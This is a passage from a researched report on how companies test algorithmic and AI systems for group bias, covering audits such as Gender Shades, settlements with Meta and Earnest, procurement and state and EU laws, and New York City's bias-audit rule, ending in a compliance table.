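In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold these programs to software developers, so the researchers could test them as ordinary customers. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, about 45% of them women and 46% with darker skin. In some widely used photo collections, only about 5% of the people had darker skin, so a company that relied on those could easily miss a problem with darker-skinned faces.

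All three programs made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. IBM's was right about only 65.3% of them, according to Biometric Update.

The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, about two months before it became public, much as security researchers warn a company about a software flaw. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

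| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

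The companies in the first audit clearly did better in 2018 than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. But without 2017 figures for the newcomers, nobody can tell how much they had improved on their own. For example, if Amazon's gap was 49 points in 2017, it narrowed as much as IBM's did without anyone naming Amazon. The researchers also picked Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the newcomers were not a random sample.

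The pattern of improvement also doesn't show whether the companies were responding to the audit. Error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. This difference is consistent with a response to the audit, but any general improvement would also have helped the other groups more, because the programs already made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

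The companies' own announcements are stronger evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions, and all three companies made large improvements within seven months. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon later released an updated version too, after public audits of its product. By then Amazon was also under pressure from civil rights groups and shareholders, so the audits were not the only cause, but they probably caused much of the improvement.

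The second audit tested the companies' products but did not check whether the companies had run their own fairness tests. IBM certainly had, because it published its own version of the audit. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. A developer who used every answer would have got an error rate much closer to 17%.

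The improvements may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* found that Amazon's and Microsoft's systems both had their smallest differences between groups when guessing sex, the task that outsiders had publicly audited. The researchers warn that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 programs, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

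Public pressure can also end fairness testing by leading a company to withdraw the product. Shareholders who cited Gender Shades asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, not to test it more thoroughly. After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, Amazon paused police use for at least a year and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a federal law. IBM also responded by leaving the face recognition market, so nobody outside the company could repeat the Gender Shades audit on its program.

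### A binding agreement: Meta's housing advertisements

The US housing department filed a complaint against Meta, then called Facebook, in August 2018. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Meta stopped letting housing advertisers choose their audience by characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. But Meta still used software to select which eligible users saw each advertisement. If a landlord tried to reach everyone in a city, the software might still show the advertisement mostly to men.

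In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which reduces differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who actually see it. Meta also had to measure those differences.

The measurement corrects for how much people use Meta's services. In an invented example, an advertiser's audience has 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Over the previous 30 days the women saw an average of 150 advertisements each and the men 100, so women received 150,000 of the 250,000 views, or 60%. If women then receive 52% of the views of a housing advertisement, the variance is 8 percentage points. Without the correction, women would seem slightly favoured, because they make up only 50% of the audience.

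While developing the system, Meta had to report its performance to the government every month, using a measure called the earth mover's distance. With two groups, this is the share of views that would have to move from one group to the other to match the eligible audience. That share is 0.08 in the example. Meta took users' sex from their profiles and estimated their race from surnames and locations, much as lenders do.

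The agreement gave Meta unusually precise duties. Every four months Meta had to report whether it had met numerical targets, and an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness had to check the report. Meta paid the reviewer, but the government could reject Meta's candidate. If Meta missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the government could start a dispute process that might end in court. Meta also had to check samples of advertisements for housing ads that its software had failed to recognise, because the system would not correct those.

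The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on the targets. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and the government could return to its lawsuit. That threat probably mattered much more to Meta than the civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department said was then the legal maximum. The two sides reached agreement, and the Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the system would cover all housing advertisements and that Meta had to meet the targets in stages. The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, confirmed that Meta had met its targets for May to August 2023.

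The Meta settlement is better evidence of sustained testing than Gender Shades, because an outsider checked the results repeatedly. The cause is also clearer, although Meta may have run internal tests before 2022 that nobody outside saw. But the agreement required no measurements for religion, disability, national origin or whether a household has children, which the Fair Housing Act also covers. The Justice Department told the court that the agreement would end on June 27, 2026, after which the settlement would no longer require any testing.

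### An order to start testing: Earnest

The student loan company Earnest seems to have lacked the testing routine that Black and colleagues found at other lenders. In an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had never tested its underwriting models for disparate impact, although the company was subject to fair lending law.

Until 2017, one of Earnest's models scored applicants partly on the average default rate of borrowers from their college. An applicant with sound finances could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this practice penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

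Earnest had a written policy requiring anyone who added a new lending criterion to certify to the compliance officer that it met the company's fair lending rules. According to the state, the officer never received a certificate. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law.

The student loan lender Earnest agreed in a settlement with Massachusetts to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025) and to test its underwriting models and automatic rejection rules every year. It must also name events that require an extra test, which may include a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, or a change in regulators' guidance. Earnest may no longer use the college default rate or a college's rank as inputs.

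Several of the agreement's terms address obstacles that staff at other companies described in interviews. Earnest must set up an oversight team with a chairperson responsible for the tests, and let anyone at the company report concerns about bias without repercussions. It must also keep a list of its models with the test results for each, which should preserve that knowledge when staff leave. But the agreement sets no minimum budget or staffing for this work.

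Earnest also has more freedom than Meta had in how it tests. The agreement doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum disparity, and an outside reviewer is optional. A weak test could therefore satisfy the wording, although the attorney general can ask for the raw data and check it.

Earnest's first written report was due about eleven months after the agreement took effect, and annual reports were due for three years after that. The reports go to the attorney general and are not automatically made public. The settlement is therefore good evidence of what a regulator can demand, but not yet of how well the company tests.

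### The US government as a customer

The federal government is a very large customer of AI companies, and in July 2025 it placed a new demand on them. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), told agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

The order doesn't prohibit tests for differences between groups. It lists "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" among the faults to be kept out of AI, but also the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias. A developer whose image generator almost always draws doctors as men could still measure this imbalance, but might hesitate to correct it.

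The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December 2025 with detailed guidance. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card, which is a document describing how a developer built and tested its product. They may, but need not, request the results of the vendor's bias tests. The guidance's example of such a test concerns politics rather than groups of people. A developer that already publishes a system card could probably meet much of the minimum without running a new test.

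By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions for applying the guidance to its own contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, spent much of the year revising a standard contract clause. Its March draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to meet the neutrality principles and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped the example but required vendors to "ensure" that they complied, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

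Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the June draft. Although the GSA is a powerful customer, it had to compromise with its suppliers, and the final clause, which took effect in October, was much softer. It requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually and drops most references to the neutrality principles, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

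The government kept the right to test models for bias itself and to suspend their use at any time. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. Under the June draft, the government could keep its test questions secret until it used the results against a vendor. Secret questions make it harder for companies to improve only on the test, which was the worry after Gender Shades, but also harder for them to know what the government considers biased.

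The GSA's AI contract clause applies to contracts in which a language model is a material feature of what the government buys, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It therefore gives companies little reason to test conventional models that screen job applicants or approve loans.

### Political neutrality and group bias in system cards

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. It gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with the two requests in each pair taking opposing viewpoints on the same subject. A model then graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot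 AI Bias*. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the grader, but two competitors scored higher than its models.

A high score on this test does not show that a model treats groups of people equally, so a company would need to test for that separately. A chatbot might write equally good essays for and against gun control, yet advise women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience.

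Anthropic's 2026 system cards include both kinds of test. One card has a section on political even-handedness, followed by one on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks, among other things, whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. For example, a model might read about a man and a woman at a meeting and be asked which of them took notes. If the passage gives no clue, the model should answer that it can't tell.

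An earlier 2026 card from Anthropic has the same two sections, of roughly similar length, so the political test did not replace the test for group bias. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported bias and integrity results generally similar to those of its previous models. One developer's cards can't show what the rest of the industry did. The benchmark also covers only question answering, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would rank job applications.

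It is unclear whether the executive order caused Anthropic's political test. Fortune (2025) placed the test's publication in the middle of the administration's campaign against "woke AI", but also described it as part of continuing work at Anthropic. The federal guidance came out four weeks after the test and suggested pairs of political prompts as an example of a bias test. Anthropic and the government may have influenced each other in either direction, or both may have adopted a fairly obvious method.

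### When pressure falls

Practitioners who fear bad press can persuade a company to set up a fairness team, but the team may not survive. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team tested the site's automatic photo cropping after users complained that it favoured white faces, and published the results in 2021. Twitter laid off almost the whole team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

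Other companies made less drastic cuts. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

A team's closure is weak evidence that testing stopped. Product engineers may take over the tests, particularly where a written procedure requires them, or the tests may end when the people who knew how to run them leave. At Meta, the housing settlement still required a report every four months, regardless of what happened to the responsible AI team. Twitter had no comparable agreement covering its photo cropping, so its new owner could end that kind of work without explaining the decision to a court.

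Pressure fell further in 2025. Meta ended its main diversity programmes that January, and other large American companies cut theirs back. These programmes mostly concerned hiring, training and suppliers, so ending them did not automatically end any tests of machine-learning systems. But it may have removed some employees who would have asked for those tests.

For lenders, the more important change was that the federal government stopped using disparate impact in fair housing and fair lending cases. The National Law Review contrasts this with the Earnest settlement. If federal examinations were the main reason for lenders' fairness work, as the interviews by Black and colleagues suggest, lenders are probably testing less now, or at least searching less hard for fairer models. Lenders still have some reason to keep testing if they expect a later administration to reverse the policy, or if they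 operate in a state like Massachusetts.

There is no good evidence yet that testing has declined overall. The hospital survey and the review by Deng and colleagues suggest that testing was growing, but most of their evidence predates the federal retreat. Anthropic was still publishing group-bias tests in 2026, although a company that publishes such tests voluntarily is not the most likely to abandon them.

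A decline could also be hard to see. A company that stops an internal test has no reason to announce it, and one that continues may describe the work as "quality" or "accuracy" to avoid a political argument. Public mentions of fairness would therefore be a poor measure of the change. Researchers would need dated test records from the same companies before and after 2025, which few companies have reason to share. But the Massachusetts attorney general will receive such records from Earnest, whose annual reports should continue until about 2029.

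## Legal texts: when the law requires, rewards or discourages testing

The student loan company Earnest must test its models under a settlement with Massachusetts. Most companies have no such settlement, so any legal reason they have to test comes from general law, which changed considerably in 2025 and 2026. The European Union postponed its main requirement to look for bias, Colorado repealed a requirement of this kind before it took effect, and California told courts to take an employer's testing into account.

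Legal texts show what incentives companies have to test for fairness, but not whether they do. A company may ignore a duty that nobody enforces, and some technology companies ran fairness tests for years without any legal requirement.

### Duties to look for bias

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to test. It classes some uses of AI, including hiring and credit assessment, as high-risk. Providers, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Their technical documentation must also describe how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. But the Act specifies no fairness metric and sets no maximum disparity, so providers have much freedom to choose their tests.

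These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will stay exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring system in November 2027 and then leaves the design alone could avoid the duties for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Vendors and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

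The same regulation makes it easier for national equality bodies to get the documents that companies keep under the Act. These bodies can request the documents through the authority that supervises the market, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. This should eventually make it easier to discover when a company has not run a test.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further than any other general state law. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on May 14.

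The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the Colorado AI Act, does not require testing. From January 1, 2027, companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters must notify people, explain unfavourable decisions and keep records for three years. They must also offer a human review where commercially reasonable. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

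Human review may correct one wrongful rejection, but it is a poor substitute for a fairness test, because a reviewer who sees one file can't tell how the system treats women or men as a group. The state also expects to spend little on enforcement. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins.

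Colorado's rules for insurers are stricter and survived the repeal. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's detailed rules require insurers to document their tests for such discrimination, the results and their response. The rules first covered life insurance, and in October 2025 the state extended them to car and health insurance. Insurers covered by the 2021 law automatically comply with the new AI law in their insurance business. In most other states, insurers have less reason to test.

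Hospitals have a vaguer duty. Since May 2025, a federal rule on discrimination in health care has required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs include race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A fairness test is an obvious way to do this, but the rule doesn't require one. The increase in hospitals' bias checks between 2023 and 2024 came before the duty applied, but some hospitals may have been preparing for it, since they had known of the rule since spring 2024.

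A hospital that checks only a tool's inputs can miss the worst problems. *Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) describes a well-known algorithm that used patients' past health-care costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had often gone without treatment, partly for financial reasons, so they looked healthier than equally sick white patients and the tool steered less care to them. A hospital reviewing the list of inputs would have seen only "past costs", which sounds harmless.

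### Credit for having tested

California's employment regulations of October 2025 give employers a reason to test hiring software for bias without requiring them to. When someone sues over discrimination by an automated system, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the employer's defence. Relevant factors include the test's quality, scope, date and results, and the employer's response to those results.

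Suppose two employers use the same screening tool, which has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. One compared selection rates six months ago, found the gap and asked the vendor to remove an input that caused part of it. The other has a four-year-old certificate from the vendor and has never tested the tool on its own applicants. Both may still lose in court, because testing doesn't make a discriminatory tool lawful. But the first employer can make a much stronger case, and the second's lack of testing can count against it.

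The California approach rewards employers for acting on test results as well as for testing. An employer that measured a large disparity and did nothing would have to show the court both the measurement and its inaction.

Connecticut will have a similar rule from October 2027, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, and employers can't defend themselves by pointing out that software made the decision. New York City is stricter and requires a yearly bias audit.

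Illinois gives employers a more indirect reason to test. Since January 1, 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for an employer there to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The statute also bans using zip codes as a proxy for such groups. It doesn't require testing, but an employer can hardly know what effect its software has without measuring it. Cunningham and Witt, privacy and technology lawyers, advise employers to test for disparate impact even where no law requires an audit. Lawyers earn money from such advice, but it is sensible where liability depends on effects.

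### When the results help the other side

A test can also help people who sue the company. If a lender or employer finds a disparity and launches the model unchanged, plaintiffs may later use its test report to show that the disparity existed and that the company knew about it.

Companies can limit this risk by having lawyers commission the test, so that attorney-client privilege may protect the report. But the privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying data, and a company usually has to waive it to use the test in its defence. Relying on privilege also discourages the company from showing the results to the engineers who could fix the model.

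US credit law offers lenders a separate privilege for "self-tests". It protects the results only if the test produced information that was not already in the loan files and the lender takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. Sending testers to a branch to pose as borrowers can qualify, but statistically comparing past loan decisions generally doesn't. Most tests of lending models are therefore probably outside the privilege.

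Colorado's new law could unintentionally discourage testing. Developers must tell their customers about a system's "known limitations", including known risks. A developer that finds its model makes more mistakes with older applicants has probably learned of a limitation that it must disclose, while a competitor that never checked knows of no such limitation to disclose. A customer who compares only the two documents will prefer the vendor that didn't test. Customers can correct for this by asking both vendors for error rates by age.

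Acting on the result of a fairness test carries its own legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. US law also forbids employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cutoffs by race or sex. Companies can still look for a better model before using one on real people, so *Ricci* gives them a reason to test early.

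### Limits on collecting group data

For most loans other than mortgages, US credit rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants their race or sex, to stop lenders from using the answers. Mortgage lenders have to request this information so that regulators can look for discrimination. Other lenders may ask for it in a self-test that meets the conditions of the privilege, but they usually estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which introduces some error.

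European law treats data on ethnicity and health, but not sex or age, as especially sensitive. A company could therefore find it much easier to test whether its model disadvantages women than an ethnic minority. The EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Amendments in 2026 extended this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI.

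Under the law, those companies are explicitly allowed, but not required, to use the sensitive data. They may do so only if other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, would not be enough. They must restrict access, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the normal retention period ends. They may then have to collect the data again for a later test.

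No other party may have access to the data, so when the vendor has the model and its customer has the information about applicants, the customer can't send the applicants' ethnicity to the vendor for a test. The extended permission now lets the customer run the test itself, provided it has the staff and the vendor gives it enough access to the model.

The National Law Review reports that European data-protection authorities accepted the extension but recommended that companies use such data only where strictly necessary and with strong safeguards. Their caution is understandable, since a database of applicants' ethnicity could do a lot of harm if someone stole it or used it to select applicants.

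### Rules that don't choose between definitions

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators trap developers by issuing frameworks that demand accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, and then criticising any system that falls short on one of them.

They illustrate this with a court that is choosing software to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate but overestimates the risk more often for Black defendants and for men. Option B makes errors equally often for all groups, but slightly more overall. Option C is as accurate as A and its errors are as evenly distributed as B's, but it needs much more sensitive personal data. None of the frameworks they examined specifies which option the court should choose.

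The risk of criticism can discourage testing. A company that calculates ten fairness metrics will probably do badly on at least one, and a critic who obtains the report can quote that result.

Bambauer and Zarsky propose that, where the law sets no clear priority, regulators should accept a system as "fair enough" if its developer made well-considered trade-offs. The developer would then have a reason to test several versions and record why it chose one. But a company could choose the most profitable version and then write a careful justification for it, so someone outside the company would need to check the reasoning.

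Their criticism applies more to broad policy documents than to American disparate impact law, which sets out three questions. A court asks first whether a practice disproportionately burdens a protected group, then whether a legitimate need justifies it, and then whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. These questions don't settle every conflict between metrics, but a company can use them to work out what to look for, including alternatives to its current model.

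### Why not testing is no safe defence

A company can be liable for disparate impact even if it avoided testing so as not to find out, because liability doesn't depend on intent or knowledge. If a rejected applicant sues, the court can order the employer to hand over its records, and the applicant's expert can use them to calculate the impact ratio. The company then learns about the disparity during the lawsuit, when fixing the model is more expensive.

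Discrimination law mostly binds the employer or lender, so vendors once had more reason to feel safe from liability. *Mobley v. Workday* has made their position less certain. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday denied that its software discriminates and argued that the employment laws he relied on did not apply to the company.

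In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed most of Mobley's case against Workday to continue. The court said Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting or recommending applicants. It dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate impact claims, which depend on how the software affected different groups. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

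Neither ruling decided that Workday's software discriminates, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow them. But a vendor can no longer assume that only its customers would be liable for discrimination. Its liability could also be larger than a customer's, since one product may screen applicants for thousands of employers.

Colorado's new law gives both the developer and the user of an AI system a reason to find out what it does. If a decision influenced by AI violates the state's discrimination law, courts must divide the fault between them. A contract can't make one side pay for the other's discrimination, except that a developer who met its disclosure duties can use a contract to protect itself against liability for uses it never intended.

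Companies have less legal reason to test for bias when a lawsuit is unlikely. Most rejected applicants don't know that software scored them, and many companies hold no data on race that an expert could analyse. A company that cares only about its legal costs may therefore decide not to test, particularly if no regulator examines it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Lenders used to test mainly because federal examiners asked about disparate impact, and the examiners have largely stopped asking. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its examinations that July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close its pending disparate-impact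 complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued in April, then removed the "effects test" that had been part of the credit regulation since 1977. The change took effect on July 21. By then the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

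Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, which under the new rule includes deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or sex. A lender might therefore worry that if a test shows one of its inputs to be a close proxy for race, someone will later cite the result as evidence of intent. Courts normally require more than knowledge of an effect to prove intent, but the possibility gives cautious lawyers another argument against testing.

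It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau points out that the act contains no wording about effects, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims. The old rule was based instead on congressional reports, including a Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

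Opponents sued in May 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the words "on the basis of" can cover effects, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The Senate report is good evidence of what Congress wanted in 1976, but today's Supreme Court gives a law's text much more weight than its history. The failed bills are weak evidence either way, because bills fail for many reasons.

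The lawsuit also contains a rare claim about how lenders are behaving. Two of the plaintiffs, the consultancy BLDS and the software company SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination. They say they have already lost work because lenders are reorganising in response to the new rule. This is consistent with the interviews with lenders. But the two companies had to show harm to sue, and the lenders that stopped using them may have moved the tests in-house.

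The old fair-lending regulation made lenders responsible for unjustified discriminatory effects, and they tested their algorithms to protect themselves. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* oversimplified this when it reported that banks would no longer have a legal duty to test for accidental bias. Other laws also still apply, because neither an executive order nor an agency rule can repeal a statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under federal laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, and Congress wrote the disparate impact standard into employment law in 1991. Applicants can therefore still sue employers, and borrowers can still sue mortgage lenders, although without much federal help.

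For other loans, lenders may face little risk under the federal credit law for decisions they make while the current rule stands, even if a later administration reverses the policy. Borrowers have up to five years to sue, but the law protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That protection doesn't extend to state law, and Massachusetts used both state and federal law against Earnest.

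### The same disparity at a lender and a music service

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women who apply for a personal loan. A music service's model puts 60% of male artists and 45% of female artists into at least one popular playlist. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases. Both companies operate in the United States and the EU, and neither has tested its model.

| Law, as of December 2026 | The lender | The music service |
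|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | Applies, but the regulator now pursues only intentional discrimination | Does not apply |
| Colorado's AI law, from January 2027 | Covers lending, but requires no test | Excludes product recommendations |
| EU AI Act | Duties on bias from December 2027 | No duty to test a music recommender for bias |

The lender has more reason to test. A state attorney general could investigate it, as one did Earnest, and EU equality law already prohibits services from putting one sex at an unjustified disadvantage. It also has about a year to prepare for the AI Act, or slightly less if it needs to find a vendor and collect data first.

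The music service faces little risk under discrimination law because the artists are neither its employees nor its borrowers. The US Civil Rights Act of 1866 bans racial discrimination in contracts, but it covers only intentional discrimination and doesn't cover sex discrimination. The service may test for commercial reasons or because artists complain, but a lawyer considering only the statutes would probably not recommend spending much on testing.

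Small changes in the facts would change this advice. If the lender offered mortgages, it could still face disparate impact claims under federal housing law. If the music service used a similar model to rank job applicants, it would be subject to US employment law and, from December 2027, to the AI Act's duties on bias for any high-risk system it had built itself.

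## Compliance records: New York City's bias audit law

New York City's hiring law creates a public record that outsiders can check for evidence of compliance. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

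### What an employer has to do

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed rules. An employer must first decide whether the law covers its software. Covered software assigns each candidate a score, rank, tag or recommendation, using a method in which the computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. A program that only transcribes interviews is exempt. The law applies only if the employer also relies heavily on the output, by considering nothing else, by giving it more weight than any other criterion, or by letting it override other conclusions, including a person's.

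Suppose two employers rent the same program. One bases 40% of its decision on the program's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience, so the law applies. The other gives the interview 34% and the score and experience 33% each. This second employer doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrides the other factors.

For covered software, the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the software, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The data must normally come from real use of the software. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it adds its own or has never used the software. It can rely on test data only if there is too little real data for a statistically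 significant audit.

The employer must then post a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must notify candidates who live in the city, on its website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but this law doesn't require the employer to provide an alternative.

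Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. They note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job advertisement, so a large employer might owe far more. Enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants can't sue under this law.

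### Scored candidates and the missing pass mark

The basic impact ratio compares selection rates, but many programs only score candidates and leave the selection to a person. For these programs, the city uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

In the agency's example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men (75%) score above the median, compared with three of the 12 Asian women (25%). The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish this figure and keep using the software, because the law requires the calculation but sets no minimum ratio. Other discrimination laws still apply, so publishing the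 figure might expose the employer to legal claims.

The median is also a poor cutoff for many jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises the required metrics for not representing how employers use these tools.

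A single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In another of the agency's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. To avoid such erratic results, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves, though few job applicants will.

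### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students behaved like job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

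| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

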